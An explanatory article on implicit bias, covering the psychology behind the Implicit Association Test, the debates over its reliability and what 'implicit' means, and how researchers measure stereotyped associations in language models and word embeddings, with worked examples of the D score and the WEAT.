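# Implicit bias in machine learning systems: what the term means and how it is used in fairness research

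## Where the idea comes from: implicit bias in psychology

Implicit bias is bias that a person or model does not openly state, unlike explicit bias, which they state or endorse when asked directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s to describe people whose judgements follow stereotypes that they would reject or do not notice. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have since borrowed the idea, along with some of the psychologists' tests, and now apply it to language models and to the people who label training data.

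*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why borrowing the idea from psychology was attractive. The researchers tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, between December 2023 and May 2024. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejected blatant statements such as "women are bad at managing people". The researchers then asked it to write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who were going to run one workshop on weddings and another on management, and to say who should lead which. GPT-4 tended to give Julia the weddings and Ben the management. A single answer like this proves little, since somebody has to lead the wedding workshop, so the evidence is the tendency over many repetitions.

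Psychologists had long described a similar gap between people's stated views and their behaviour. Most Americans tell pollsters that they favour integrated schools and equal opportunity at work, but Bai and colleagues point out that race still affects whom they help, date and hire.

### Learned models and two kinds of bias

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the program's output fits a set of examples. If a model behaves as though management goes with men, the most likely source is the examples, because no programmer writes such a rule. A language model is a learned model of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the words so far, and produces sentences by picking one token after another. Much of the text it learns from comes from the web, and *Bias in AI systems*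 traces the social stereotypes in such models to that source.

Developers then usually put the model through alignment training to make it helpful and discourage offensive output. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* credits this method with effectively suppressing hate speech and overt stereotypes. All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues had gone through it, so GPT-4's rejection of the blatant statement is unsurprising and doesn't show how far the training reached beyond such statements.

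Annotators are the people who supply ratings and labels. An annotator might mark a comment as abusive or harmless, or pick the better of two answers, and the model learns from those choices. People do similar work to test models. For one benchmark that *Bias in AI systems* describes, five crowd-workers in the United States score each model response on a four-point scale.

"Bias" has two meanings that are easily confused. In statistics it means systematic error. If θ is the true value of some quantity and θ̂ is the estimate, the bias is the average of θ̂ over many repetitions, minus θ. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy on average has a bias of +2. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the random variation but does not remove the bias. Social bias means stereotypes about groups of people, or worse treatment of them. Bai and colleagues use "bias" in the social sense, to mean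 stereotypical associations, and note that disciplines use the word differently.

Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose a firm underpays women, and a model trained on its records predicts salaries there. Its predictions for women may be low but exactly right on average, so they have no statistical bias. If the firm then uses the predictions to set its offers, it continues to underpay women. The faulty bathroom scale is statistically biased but is not unfair to any group. *AI biases as asymmetries* uses "bias" more neutrally, to mean any asymmetry. Language models depend on asymmetries in which words occur together, and a model without any would be useless, so "unbiased" cannot mean free of all learned associations.

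### From memory research to attitudes

The psychological idea grew out of research on amnesia. In the 1970s, memory researchers found that patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, reliably improved at difficult tasks with practice, even though they could recall nothing of the practice sessions. In *The Implicit Revolution*, the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji describe what followed. Researchers found related effects in college students, the phenomenon was named "implicit memory" in 1985, and within a decade social psychologists were using the same indirect methods to study attitudes and stereotypes.

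Greenwald and Banaji argued for that move in *Implicit Social Cognition* (1995), illustrating it with a word puzzle. People glance at a list of words and later complete word fragments with whatever comes to mind. They tend to produce words from the list, even when they are poor at recalling or recognising it. The earlier experience affects what they do, even though they can't report it.

From this Greenwald and Banaji built a template. An implicit C is an "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) trace of past experience" that influences some class of responses R. Put "attitude" for C and evaluations of a person or thing for R, and the result is an implicit attitude, a liking or disliking that shapes a judgement without the judge's recognising where it came from. Put "stereotype" for C, and the trace shapes what qualities the judge attributes to members of a group. An employer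 might sincerely disavow prejudice and still rate an applicant lower because of associations absorbed years earlier. (Psychologists still argue over whether lack of awareness belongs in the definition.)

Direct measures, such as questionnaires, rely on people being able to look inward and report their attitudes accurately. If implicit attitudes are by definition ones that people cannot report, a questionnaire will miss them. Researchers then need an indirect measure, a test that infers an attitude from performance on some other task.

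Greenwald and Banaji looked for parallels between research on memory and research on social judgement. They conceded that this approach gave little opportunity to disprove their general thesis, because a researcher could always blame an unfavourable result on a badly chosen task. Most of their evidence came from North America in the late twentieth century, so they expected some of the details to be specific to that culture. They also had no way to measure how much more strongly one person held an implicit attitude than another, so much of what their theory implied could not be tested in 1995.

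### How the Implicit Association Test works

Three years later, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced a candidate for the missing instrument in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. The Implicit Association Test, or IAT, is a timed sorting task based on the observation that people find it easy to give the same response to two categories they associate with each other, and are slower when they don't associate the two.

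The original test had five steps. Today's standard form has seven blocks of trials, because each of the two combined tasks now takes up two blocks. Take a version about gender and careers, in which the participant sorts words with a left key and a right key:

1. Names appear one at a time. Male names go left, female names go right.
2. Words appear instead. Career words such as "salary" go left, home words such as "kitchen" go right.
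3. Names and words alternate. Male names and career words share the left key; female names and home words share the right.
4. The same combined task continues, for more data.
5. Names only, with the sides swapped: female names left, male names right.
6. Names and words alternate again, but now female names share the left key with career words, and male names share the right key with home words.
7. The same combined task continues.

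Researchers ask the participant only to put each item in its proper category, not to give an opinion about women and careers. If the person is slower in blocks 6 and 7 than in blocks 3 and 4, researchers infer that the person associates men with careers and women with home more strongly than the reverse.

The standard score, D, turns the slowdown into a single number. *Implicit Associations between Adverbs of Place and Actions*, a study that uses the method, lays out the arithmetic. Very slow responses, above 10,000 milliseconds, drop out, and so do very fast ones. Each wrong answer gets a penalty: in place of its actual time the researcher enters the average of the correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. Then, writing M for the mean time in a block and SD for the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the times in two blocks taken together,

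D = ½ × [(M₆ − M₃) / SD₃,₆ + (M₇ − M₄) / SD₄,₇]

Here are invented times for one participant who makes no errors. Real blocks are much longer.

| Block | Pairing | Times (ms) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | male + career, female + home | 500, 600, 700, 1000 | 700 |
| 4 | male + career, female + home | 500, 600, 600, 900 | 650 |
| 6 | female + career, male + home | 600, 700, 800, 1100 | 800 |
| 7 | female + career, male + home | 500, 700, 900, 1100 | 800 |

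The mean times in blocks 3 and 6 differ by 100 milliseconds. The eight times in those two blocks have a standard deviation of about 207, so the first fraction is 100/207, or 0.48. For blocks 4 and 7, the difference is 150 milliseconds and the standard deviation is about 219, which gives 0.69. D is the average of the two fractions, about 0.58, in the stereotypical direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because people differ in speed. If this participant had taken exactly twice as long on every trial, the differences in milliseconds and the standard deviations would both have doubled, and D would have stayed at 0.58.

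In the experiment that made the test famous, Greenwald and colleagues gave 26 White American students a version with Black and White first names and pleasant and unpleasant words. On average the students were 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a questionnaire that asked them to place each group on scales such as good–bad, 19 of the 26 had expressed either no preference or a preference for Black people. Only one of the 26 scored that way on the IAT. Across all the questionnaires the correlation with IAT scores averaged just .14. (A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.)

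The gap depends partly on the questionnaire. When the same students marked how warmly they felt towards each group on a drawing of a thermometer, they did report a preference for White people, about half as large as the one on the IAT.

### How good a measure it is

A score of zero on the Implicit Association Test should mean no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that for race the neutral point is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean the test overstates the share of people with a pro-White preference by about 30%. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, defend the zero point with a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) covering 36 studies and 9,808 people. They used a theory of how a person's associations fit together to derive predictions that should hold only if zero means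 no difference. The data matched those predictions almost exactly, though this supports the zero point only to the extent that the theory is sound.

A bigger problem is that a person's scores change between occasions. The 2021 paper, whose 22 authors include the test's inventor, reports an average correlation of .50 between scores on two occasions, based on 58 studies. The parts of the test agree much better within a single sitting, with an average internal consistency of .80. So the IAT measures something systematic on the day, but a good part of it has changed by the next occasion. Greenwald and colleagues accept that .50 is too low to diagnose an individual from one test, though it is adequate for comparing groups. Their remedy is to repeat the test, as with blood pressure readings, and they report that the average of eight tests reaches a reliability of .89. The standard Spearman–Brown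 formula gives the same figure for eight measurements that correlate at .50: (8 × .50) / (1 + 7 × .50) ≈ .89.

Self-reports are more stable over time than implicit measures. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski compared the two over one to two months, for racial attitudes, political attitudes and people's views of themselves. In *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism*, Gawronski (2019) gives the average stability as .54 for implicit measures and .75 for explicit ones. He also points out that IAT scores contain systematic error, which is bias in the statistical sense. Part of a person's score reflects how well they can override a dominant response, which has nothing to do with race or gender.

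Implicit measures correlate only weakly with behaviour. Gawronski finds average correlations between .12 and .28 in meta-analyses of these measures, including those by Greenwald and colleagues (2009), Oswald and colleagues (2013) and Kurdi and colleagues (2019). Even a correlation of .28 leaves about 92% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. Oswald and colleagues concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than a questionnaire does. Kurdi and colleagues, however, found that IAT scores add some predictive power to self-reports.

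Lasting changes in the scores are also hard to produce. Lai and colleagues compared 17 interventions meant to reduce implicit bias, then tested whether the effects of the nine most effective lasted. All nine lowered scores immediately, but the effects had worn off by the follow-up. In a meta-analysis of attempts to shift implicit measures, Forscher and colleagues (2019) found reason to doubt that changing the scores changes behaviour. If an association drives a behaviour, weakening the association should weaken the behaviour. The failure to find this effect is stronger evidence against a causal link than a low correlation is, although the changes in score may have been too brief to show up in behaviour.

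### The defence, and the case for asking people

In *Understanding Implicit Bias*, Michael Brownstein, Alex Madva and Gawronski argue that the critics have set the wrong standard. They compare the correlations between implicit bias measures and behaviour with others that social scientists take seriously: .24 between scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, and first-year college grades, and .2 to .3 between IQ and income. What people say they believe about other groups correlates with their behaviour at only .12. They point out that liking hot dogs does not mean eating one at 7:30 in the morning. Attitudes affect behaviour only in some circumstances, so averaging over all circumstances is bound to produce a small correlation.

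The correlation between test scores and behaviour is higher under some conditions. In 167 studies of a related kind of test, Cameron and colleagues found an average correlation of .28, which rose to .4 where theory predicted a link and fell to about zero where it did not. Kurdi and colleagues found a correlation of .37 when the IAT and the behaviour closely matched in subject. Gawronski contrasts this with .02 when they did not match, but Brownstein and colleagues tie the .37 to a narrower set of studies, which also used the standard form of the test and a graded, comparative measure of behaviour. The .37 is best read as the correlation the IAT can reach in favourable conditions.

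Gawronski himself describes a weakness in this defence. Most theories in the field hold that implicit measures should predict spontaneous behaviour better than deliberate behaviour. Studies that compare the two directly tend to find this difference, but meta-analyses that compare results across studies do not. The individual studies may have been false positives, or researchers may measure spontaneous behaviour too crudely, often with a single item, for the difference to show up across studies. The evidence so far is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

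Brownstein and colleagues discuss a study of stability in which Gschwendner and colleagues tested German participants twice, two weeks apart, on their associations with German and Turkish faces. The two scores correlated at .29 when the background was a picture of a garden, and at .72 when it was a picture of a mosque, which gave everyone the same relevant context. This is one study, and Brownstein and colleagues say it needs replicating, but it suggests that some of the instability in scores comes from whatever happens to be on a person's mind.

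Average scores over large populations are steadier than individual scores. Payne and colleagues found that the mean scores of American states correlated at .76 from one year to the next, and proposed that the test measures situations more than people. Hehman and colleagues found larger racial disparities in police shootings in metropolitan areas with higher average implicit bias, after adjusting for explicit bias, segregation and crime. Such correlations do not establish that the bias causes the shootings, but they are evidence that the scores are not just noise.

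Gawronski has since moved further towards the critics. In *Nature Reviews Psychology*, he and Olivier Corneille argue that self-reports are better instruments than implicit measures. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) summarises their case in *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*. Self-reports are more consistent and more stable, and Corneille and Gawronski maintain that they also predict behaviour better, including spontaneous behaviour. Regional averages of self-reports show much the same patterns as regional averages of IAT scores, and often predict outcomes better. People can also predict their own implicit scores fairly well, so it is doubtful that the test measures anything hidden from them.

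Psychologists built indirect tests in large part because people can lie on questionnaires or flatter themselves. Corneille and Gawronski argue that implicit measures have the same problem, because scores shift when the experimenter stresses that unprejudiced answers are wanted. They still see a use for implicit measures in particular kinds of research, but they want psychologists to justify choosing one over a well-designed question.

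## What "implicit" can mean: indirect, automatic, associative or unconscious

Critics and defenders of implicit measures do not always mean the same thing by "implicit". In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) found three main uses of the word in research on attitudes. Some researchers call an attitude implicit because they measured it indirectly, others because it affects people automatically, and others because they think it consists of mental associations. Journalists and diversity trainers usually mean that the bias is unconscious.

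The meaning of "implicit" can shift within a single article. Corneille and Hütter point to one by Greenwald and Lai, whose abstract mentions attitudes and stereotypes "of which the actor may lack awareness", but whose closing recommendations advise against taking "implicit" to mean "unconscious".

### Implicit as indirectly measured

In the narrowest sense, a bias is implicit if a researcher found it with an indirect measure such as the IAT. Greenwald and Banaji adopted this meaning in 2017. They said that what indirect measures detect need not be unconscious, nor what direct measures detect conscious. They also admitted to "occasionally lapsing" into using the word as if it meant more.

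Corneille and Hütter think such lapses are hard to avoid. Strictly, "implicit" describes a procedure and has no bearing on any theory of the mind, but loose use of the word suggests that the choice of test reveals what kind of mental process is at work, which it doesn't.

It is also unclear which tests count as implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* entry describes a survey that asks what people think of someone called Darnell, a stereotypically Black name. Respondents state their opinion of Darnell explicitly, but the measurement is indirect because the researcher infers their attitude to race from that opinion. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) lists 21 instruments that psychologists conventionally call implicit. Many other tests are just as indirect, and psychologists exclude them only by convention.

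### Implicit as automatic

Other psychologists, notably Jan De Houwer, call a response implicit if an attitude influences it automatically. "Automatic" covers several things, which John Bargh separated in 1994:

- unaware: the person does not notice the influence;
- unintended: it happens without the person meaning it to;
- efficient: it takes little attention, so it carries on when the person is busy with something else;
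- uncontrollable: the person cannot stop it, even by trying.

For De Houwer, any one of these is enough, but they do not always occur together. A fluent typist finds the keys with hardly any attention, yet means to type and can stop. Someone taking the IAT does not intend to slow down when the pairings go against a stereotype, and has trouble preventing it, but usually notices it happening. This lack of control is only partial, since people can deliberately alter their scores to some extent.

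Experiments on race and guns show why it matters which feature a researcher means by "implicit". Payne and colleagues (2005) showed participants a Black or a White face, then very briefly a gun or a harmless object, then a pattern that covered the object. In this kind of task, people mistake harmless objects for guns more often after seeing a Black face. When participants could change their answers without seeing the object again, they corrected almost all their errors. They had evidently seen the object well enough but responded too hastily, so the effect of race was unintended.

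Correll and colleagues (2015) tried the same thing with a more realistic task, in which participants decided whether to shoot people who appeared against real-world backgrounds. This time participants corrected only a few of their errors, and a strong racial bias remained. In *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, a reply to commentaries on the 2022 article, Gawronski and colleagues take this as evidence that race unconsciously affected what participants saw. That goes a little beyond the data, because people who leave an error uncorrected have not noticed it but might still know that race tends to sway them.

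Another problem with defining "implicit" as "automatic", as Corneille and Hütter point out, is that every task involves some automatic processing, including filling in a questionnaire. They cite a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore that asked people directly how satisfied they were with their lives. The weather affected people's mood, which automatically influenced their answers without their recognising it.

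### Implicit as associative

An association, in this sense, is a link between two ideas that can be strong or weak but doesn't specify how they relate. For example, someone may associate aspirin with headaches. The belief that aspirin relieves headaches is a proposition, because it specifies the relation and can be true or false. Similarly, links between "Mary", "love" and "Paul" don't show who loves whom.

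Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski (2019), in *What do implicit measures measure?*, separate three claims that "associative" can cover. The first is that people learn by registering that two things occur together, whatever the relation between them. The second is that memory may store bare links. The third is that a link may influence what people do even when they reject it as false. None of these claims implies that the association is unconscious, since most people who think of salt when they hear "pepper" know that they do.

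An experiment by Moran and Bar-Anan (2013) seemed to be strong evidence for associative learning. Participants encountered neutral stimuli that either started or stopped a pleasant or an unpleasant sound. They said they preferred a stimulus that stopped an unpleasant sound to one that stopped a pleasant sound. On the IAT, however, they favoured stimuli that had occurred with pleasant sounds, whether those stimuli started or stopped them.

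Bading and colleagues (2020) then changed the categories that participants had to sort. When the task grouped the stimuli by whether they started or stopped a sound, the scores reflected that distinction. The scores also reflected the grouping when the task put stimuli that started a pleasant sound together with those that stopped an unpleasant one. Participants had learned the relations, and the original result was due in large part to how the researchers had set up the test.

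The attitudes that these tests detect also sometimes change quickly, although many associative theories predict slow change. Van Dessel and colleagues told participants that Gandhi had refused medical treatment for his wife, who died, but had accepted it when he himself fell ill. Favourable IAT scores for Gandhi quickly reversed. "Associative" is best understood as a disputed theory about why people score as they do, so it is a poor definition of what the tests measure.

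### Implicit as unconscious

Gawronski and colleagues define bias as an effect of social category cues, such as a name or skin colour, on how someone responds. They call the bias implicit if the person is unaware of this effect and explicit otherwise. This definition avoids circular explanations, such as saying that a manager turns down women because of an implicit bias when the only evidence of that bias is that the manager turns down women.

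Gawronski and colleagues' definition concerns only whether people are aware that a characteristic such as skin colour influenced their behaviour. People who call the police about a Black man waiting in a café know what he looks like and know that they are making the call, but they may not know that his skin colour led them to make it.

Brownstein and colleagues distinguish three things people may not know about an attitude: where it came from, what it is, and what it does. An avowed racist may have no idea where those views came from, and may sincerely deny that they affected the treatment of a particular job applicant. Because people can be unaware of the source and effects of explicit attitudes too, only unawareness of an attitude's content could distinguish implicit attitudes from explicit ones.

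Russell Fazio and colleagues developed evaluative priming, a test that measures how quickly people classify a word as good or bad just after seeing something such as a face. They argued that a strong attitude comes to mind without any intention when the person meets its object. They objected to calling the attitude itself implicit, and they never claimed that people do not know their own attitudes, an idea that came from Greenwald and Banaji.

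### Why a biased test score may not be an unconscious bias

On their own definition, Gawronski and colleagues argue, a biased score on an implicit measure is not an implicit bias. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A bias is implicit only if the person is unaware that a social category cue affects their response.
2. People taking the IAT usually are aware of this, because they notice themselves slowing down and making mistakes.
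3. People can also report the bias before they take the test, since they predict their scores accurately.
4. The scores are not a specific sign of unconscious bias in other behaviour, because they predict conscious bias equally well.
5. So there is no good reason to treat a biased score as implicit bias, or as an indicator of it.

Kate Ratliff and Colin Smith, two of the commentators, object that people may notice the effect on some trials and not on others. Gawronski and colleagues agree that this is probably true, but reply that if participants noticed the effect half the time, it would be just as reasonable to call the test a measure of conscious bias.

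Other implicit measures may also differ from the IAT here. In the affect misattribution procedure, people rate an ambiguous image, such as a Chinese character they cannot read, just after seeing a photograph they have been told to ignore. The photograph influences their ratings anyway. In *The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) Measures Evaluations without Intention or Awareness*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and colleagues (2023) argue from seven experiments with 2,350 participants that this influence can occur without people noticing it.

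The evidence about other behaviour is limited. It comes from the 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues, the only one to compare behaviour that people knew was biased with behaviour that they didn't know was biased. Researchers in this area rarely check whether participants are aware of their bias. They might measure how far people sit from a Black person, for example, without asking whether they noticed that race affected their choice. So the meta-analysis presumably had to rely on judgements about what participants were likely to notice.

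Those who think the tests reveal unconscious attitudes have often cited the weak correlation between implicit and explicit measures, which averages .2 to .25. Unawareness would produce a low correlation, but random error in the tests and reluctance to admit to prejudice also lower it. The correlation is quite high among people who make little effort to control prejudiced reactions and close to zero among those who try hard to, which suggests that some people know about their bias but don't report it.

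### Whether people can predict their own scores

The most direct evidence about awareness comes from Hahn and colleagues (2014). They asked participants to predict their IAT results for five pairs of social groups, and then gave them the tests. The median correlation between a person's predictions and results was around .65. Accuracy did not depend on whether participants had taken an IAT before, or on how much the researchers told them about the test. Participants predicted their own results more accurately than those of people in general, so they were not just guessing what most people's scores look like.

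Participants accurately predicted the pattern of their results in all 17 exact replications that Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*. Hahn ran or closely supervised all of these replications, but *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends the result to other implicit measures.

If people know their biases, it is unclear why so many seem surprised by their IAT results. Gawronski and colleagues think the labels surprise them. A participant may correctly expect to favour White people, think of this as a small preference, and then read that it is "strong". Ratliff and Smith disagree because people in their research reacted defensively even when told they had a slight preference, and even when they had taken an IAT before. Gawronski and colleagues respond with a classroom exercise in which students sort flowers and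 insects together with good and bad words. The students know they prefer flowers, but are still surprised at how hard it is to pair insects with good words. Neither the exercise nor the defensive reactions clearly show why people are surprised by their results.

Another commentator, Ian Krajbich, suggests that asking people to predict their IAT scores may create the awareness that the predictions are supposed to measure. Hahn and Gawronski's *Facing one's implicit biases* offers some support for this, as people who predicted their scores became more willing to acknowledge that they were biased. But Gawronski and colleagues reply that an attitude people can report when asked is not unconscious in any useful sense. Otherwise, a person's fondness for their best friend would be unconscious whenever they were thinking of something else.

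A more serious objection is that people might predict their scores without introspection, by inferring them from their opinions, upbringing or knowledge of their society. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi investigated how people make these predictions in large-scale studies published in 2023. With David Melnikoff, they then tried to separate introspection from inference in *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* (2026).

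An early version of that work, *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined*, reports eight experiments with 6,794 participants. The researchers gave participants new attitudes using methods that pushed their implicit and explicit attitudes in opposite directions. On average, participants' predictions of their implicit scores wrongly moved in the direction of their explicit attitudes. Individual predictions were still slightly informative, with a standardised coefficient of .20 (0 would mean that predictions gave no information about scores). The coefficient was .38 among people whose two attitudes agreed and .11 among those whose attitudes conflicted. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious and that people mostly infer their scores.

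This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require introspection, but it may not explain what Hahn's participants were doing. Their questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their IAT scores, as usual, so they cannot have based their predictions simply on the attitudes they were willing to report. Attitudes formed in the laboratory are also only minutes old, and people may be better at sensing a reaction they have had for years. One small study suggests that introspection can contribute. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, exposed some of their 204 participants 30 times to an unfamiliar stimulus, too briefly to be noticed. Those participants accurately predicted their implicit evaluations of it, while participants with no exposure did not.

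People can predict their IAT scores for familiar social groups, but it is unclear how. If Kurdi and colleagues are right, the claim that people are aware of what the IAT detects loses its best support. Even then, a biased score would not necessarily be implicit bias as Gawronski and colleagues define it, because their definition depends on whether people know what influences their behaviour, not whether they know their attitudes.

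### Three hard cases

Maria is quick to associate Black men with danger. She knows this, dislikes it and will say so if asked. Tom favours White-sounding names when he reads job applications, but would sincerely deny it. Jones, a character invented by Reis-Dennis and Yao in *‘I Love Women’*, openly believes that White people are superior by nature. He also believes that God loves everybody, so on a questionnaire he rates his warmth towards both races as ten out of ten.

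| Is the bias implicit in the sense of... | Maria | Tom | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| indirectly measured? | Yes, if a timed test detects it | Yes, if an experiment with names detects it | Yes, if a timed test detects it |
| automatic? | Yes, it is unintended | Yes, he is unaware of it | His quick reactions may be, but he endorses them |
| associative? | Probably | Unclear | No, he holds a definite belief |
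| unconscious? | No | Yes | No |

A researcher who gave Jones the warmth questionnaire and an IAT would probably classify him as an egalitarian with an implicit bias, which is absurd. The questionnaire did not cover his beliefs. Reis-Dennis and Yao argue that researchers have not ruled out this explanation for the gap between people's stated attitudes and their test scores.

Tom is the purest case of unconscious bias, but it is hard to show that people like him exist. In a study by Norton and colleagues (2004), participants compared a man and a woman applying for a job. They preferred the man whether he had more experience and less education or the reverse, and each time they cited whichever qualification favoured him. They may have believed their reasons, or they may have been making excuses. Gawronski and colleagues suggest looking for bias in people who are both strongly motivated and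 able to correct it. If the bias persists, the most likely explanation is that they are unaware of it.

Few studies have met that standard. Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022) rejects the definition on the ground that there is no scientific evidence that prejudice is unconscious. Gawronski and colleagues accept that the evidence is scarce, but attribute this to researchers having spent decades studying IAT scores instead. A definition can be clear before anyone knows how many cases fit it, but without more evidence, claims about how common unconscious bias is are premature.

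Several commentators would prefer "implicit" to mean unintended, which would make IAT scores a straightforward example of implicit bias. Gawronski and colleagues object that Tom's kind of bias would then still be overlooked. They now recommend that researchers write "unintentional" or "unconscious", whichever they mean.

### The same questions for a model

The indirect sense is the easiest to apply to language models. A bias is implicit in this sense if it appears when the model performs a task but not when someone asks it about the groups concerned. GPT-4 shows such a bias, since it tends to give Julia the wedding workshop but rejects sexist statements. A researcher can establish this from the model's answers alone, without assuming anything about a mind. The warning from Jones applies here too, because a model may pass a direct question only because the question was crude.

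Bargh's four features need to be considered separately. Control has a simple counterpart in models, which is whether the bias remains when the model is instructed to ignore race or gender. Efficiency has a rougher counterpart. Many recent models write reasoning tokens, text in which they work towards an answer, and a researcher can check whether the bias is present when the model has to answer immediately. Intention is harder to apply because it isn't obvious what it would mean for a model to intend a stereotyped answer. A researcher can ask whether the user or the developer wanted that answer, but this concerns people's intentions rather than the model's.

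A model has an implicit bias in the associative sense if it has learned a link between a group and an attribute, whether or not it would assert any relation between them. In older systems that represent each word as a list of numbers, this link is the similarity between two words' lists. A language model can also answer questions about relations, such as who loves whom, so distinguishing a bare link from something more like a belief is as hard as it is with people.

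Awareness has the least obvious counterpart in a model. Researchers can change the name on a job application, see whether the model's decision changes, and check whether the model mentions the name when it explains the decision. This tests whether the explanation is accurate, but it does not establish that the model can be aware or unaware of anything. An inaccurate explanation also has more than one possible cause, as in Tom's case. Asking a model to predict its own bias raises the same problem that Kurdi and colleagues raised about people. A model trained on a lot of writing about stereotypes, some of it about language models, could predict its own behaviour correctly from that writing alone.

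## Bias as association: what models learn from patterns in text

The first researchers to look for implicit bias in machines used the term in its associative sense. They examined word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems use to represent words. Embeddings cannot answer questions, so researchers have no stated opinions to compare with the associations. "Implicit" here means only that researchers infer a link between a group and an attribute from the numbers.

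### Why words used alike get similar numbers

An embedding algorithm learns from which words appear near each other. GloVe, a widely used example, starts with a table that has a row and a column for every word, in which each cell records how often two words occur within a few words of each other. The rows for "doctor" and "nurse" are similar because both words often appear near "hospital", "patient" and "ward". GloVe in effect compresses each row into about 300 numbers while keeping as much of the pattern as it can. Words with the same neighbours can therefore get similar numbers even if they rarely or never appear together, as with "colour" and "color".

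The algorithm treats all regularities in the text alike. If "she" appears near "nurse" more often than "he" does, the algorithm learns that pattern in the same way it learns that "nurse" often appears near "hospital".

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs four lists of words. Two lists of target words, X and Y, might be male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, might be about careers and family. In place of reaction times, the test uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers (vectors) point in the same direction:

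cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The association of a single word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

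The effect size, d, compares the two lists of targets, using the standard deviation of s over all the target words together:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / SD of s over X and Y

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers and only one word per attribute list: "salary" at (1, 0) and "home" at (0, 1).

| Name | Vector | Cosine with "salary" | Cosine with "home" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
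| John | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Paul | (12, 5) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Amy | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Joan | (8, 15) | 0.47 | 0.88 | −0.41 |

The average of s is 0.37 for the men and −0.31 for the women, a difference of 0.68. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.37 (dividing by the number of words), so d is about 1.8.

A permutation test then shows how easily chance could produce such a result. It pools the names, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how many splits give a difference at least as large as the original. Four names allow six splits, and only the original split gives a difference this large, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Even a perfect separation of four names is therefore weak evidence. The real test of careers and family used eight names on each side, which allow 12,870 splits.

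A high effect size d means that the two lists of names separate cleanly, but the associations themselves may be faint, and both groups may lean the same way. Dividing every s in the table by ten would leave d unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. Adding 0.5 to every s would also leave d unchanged, although all four names would then be closer to "salary" than to "home". The largest possible d is 2, which occurs when all the words in X share one score and all the words in Y share another.

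### What the test found

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that the algorithm's developers had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They took their word lists from published psychology experiments, which kept them from choosing words to suit the result. Some of the Black names were too rare in the web text to use, so the researchers dropped them and removed an equal number of White names at random.

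| Association | People (IAT), d | GloVe (WEAT), d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| White names pleasant, Black names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names career, female names family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words maths, female words arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words science, female words arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |
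| Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names pleasant, old people's unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

Every association they tested appeared in the embedding. The two columns are on different scales, though, because one reflects variation in people's response times and the other reflects variation between words. The values 1.81 and 0.72 therefore don't mean that GloVe associates men with careers more than twice as strongly as people do.

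The researchers also tested names from an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and found that applicants with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The White names in that experiment were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues treat this as further evidence that implicit bias helps to explain the employers' behaviour. This evidence is thin because employers could hold the same association found in web text without it having affected whom they called.

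Some of the embedding's associations are accurate. For 50 occupations, the researchers calculated how much closer each word was to female words than to male ones. This score correlated at .90 with the percentage of women in the occupation in the United States in 2015. For 50 first names that both men and women have, the score correlated at .84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

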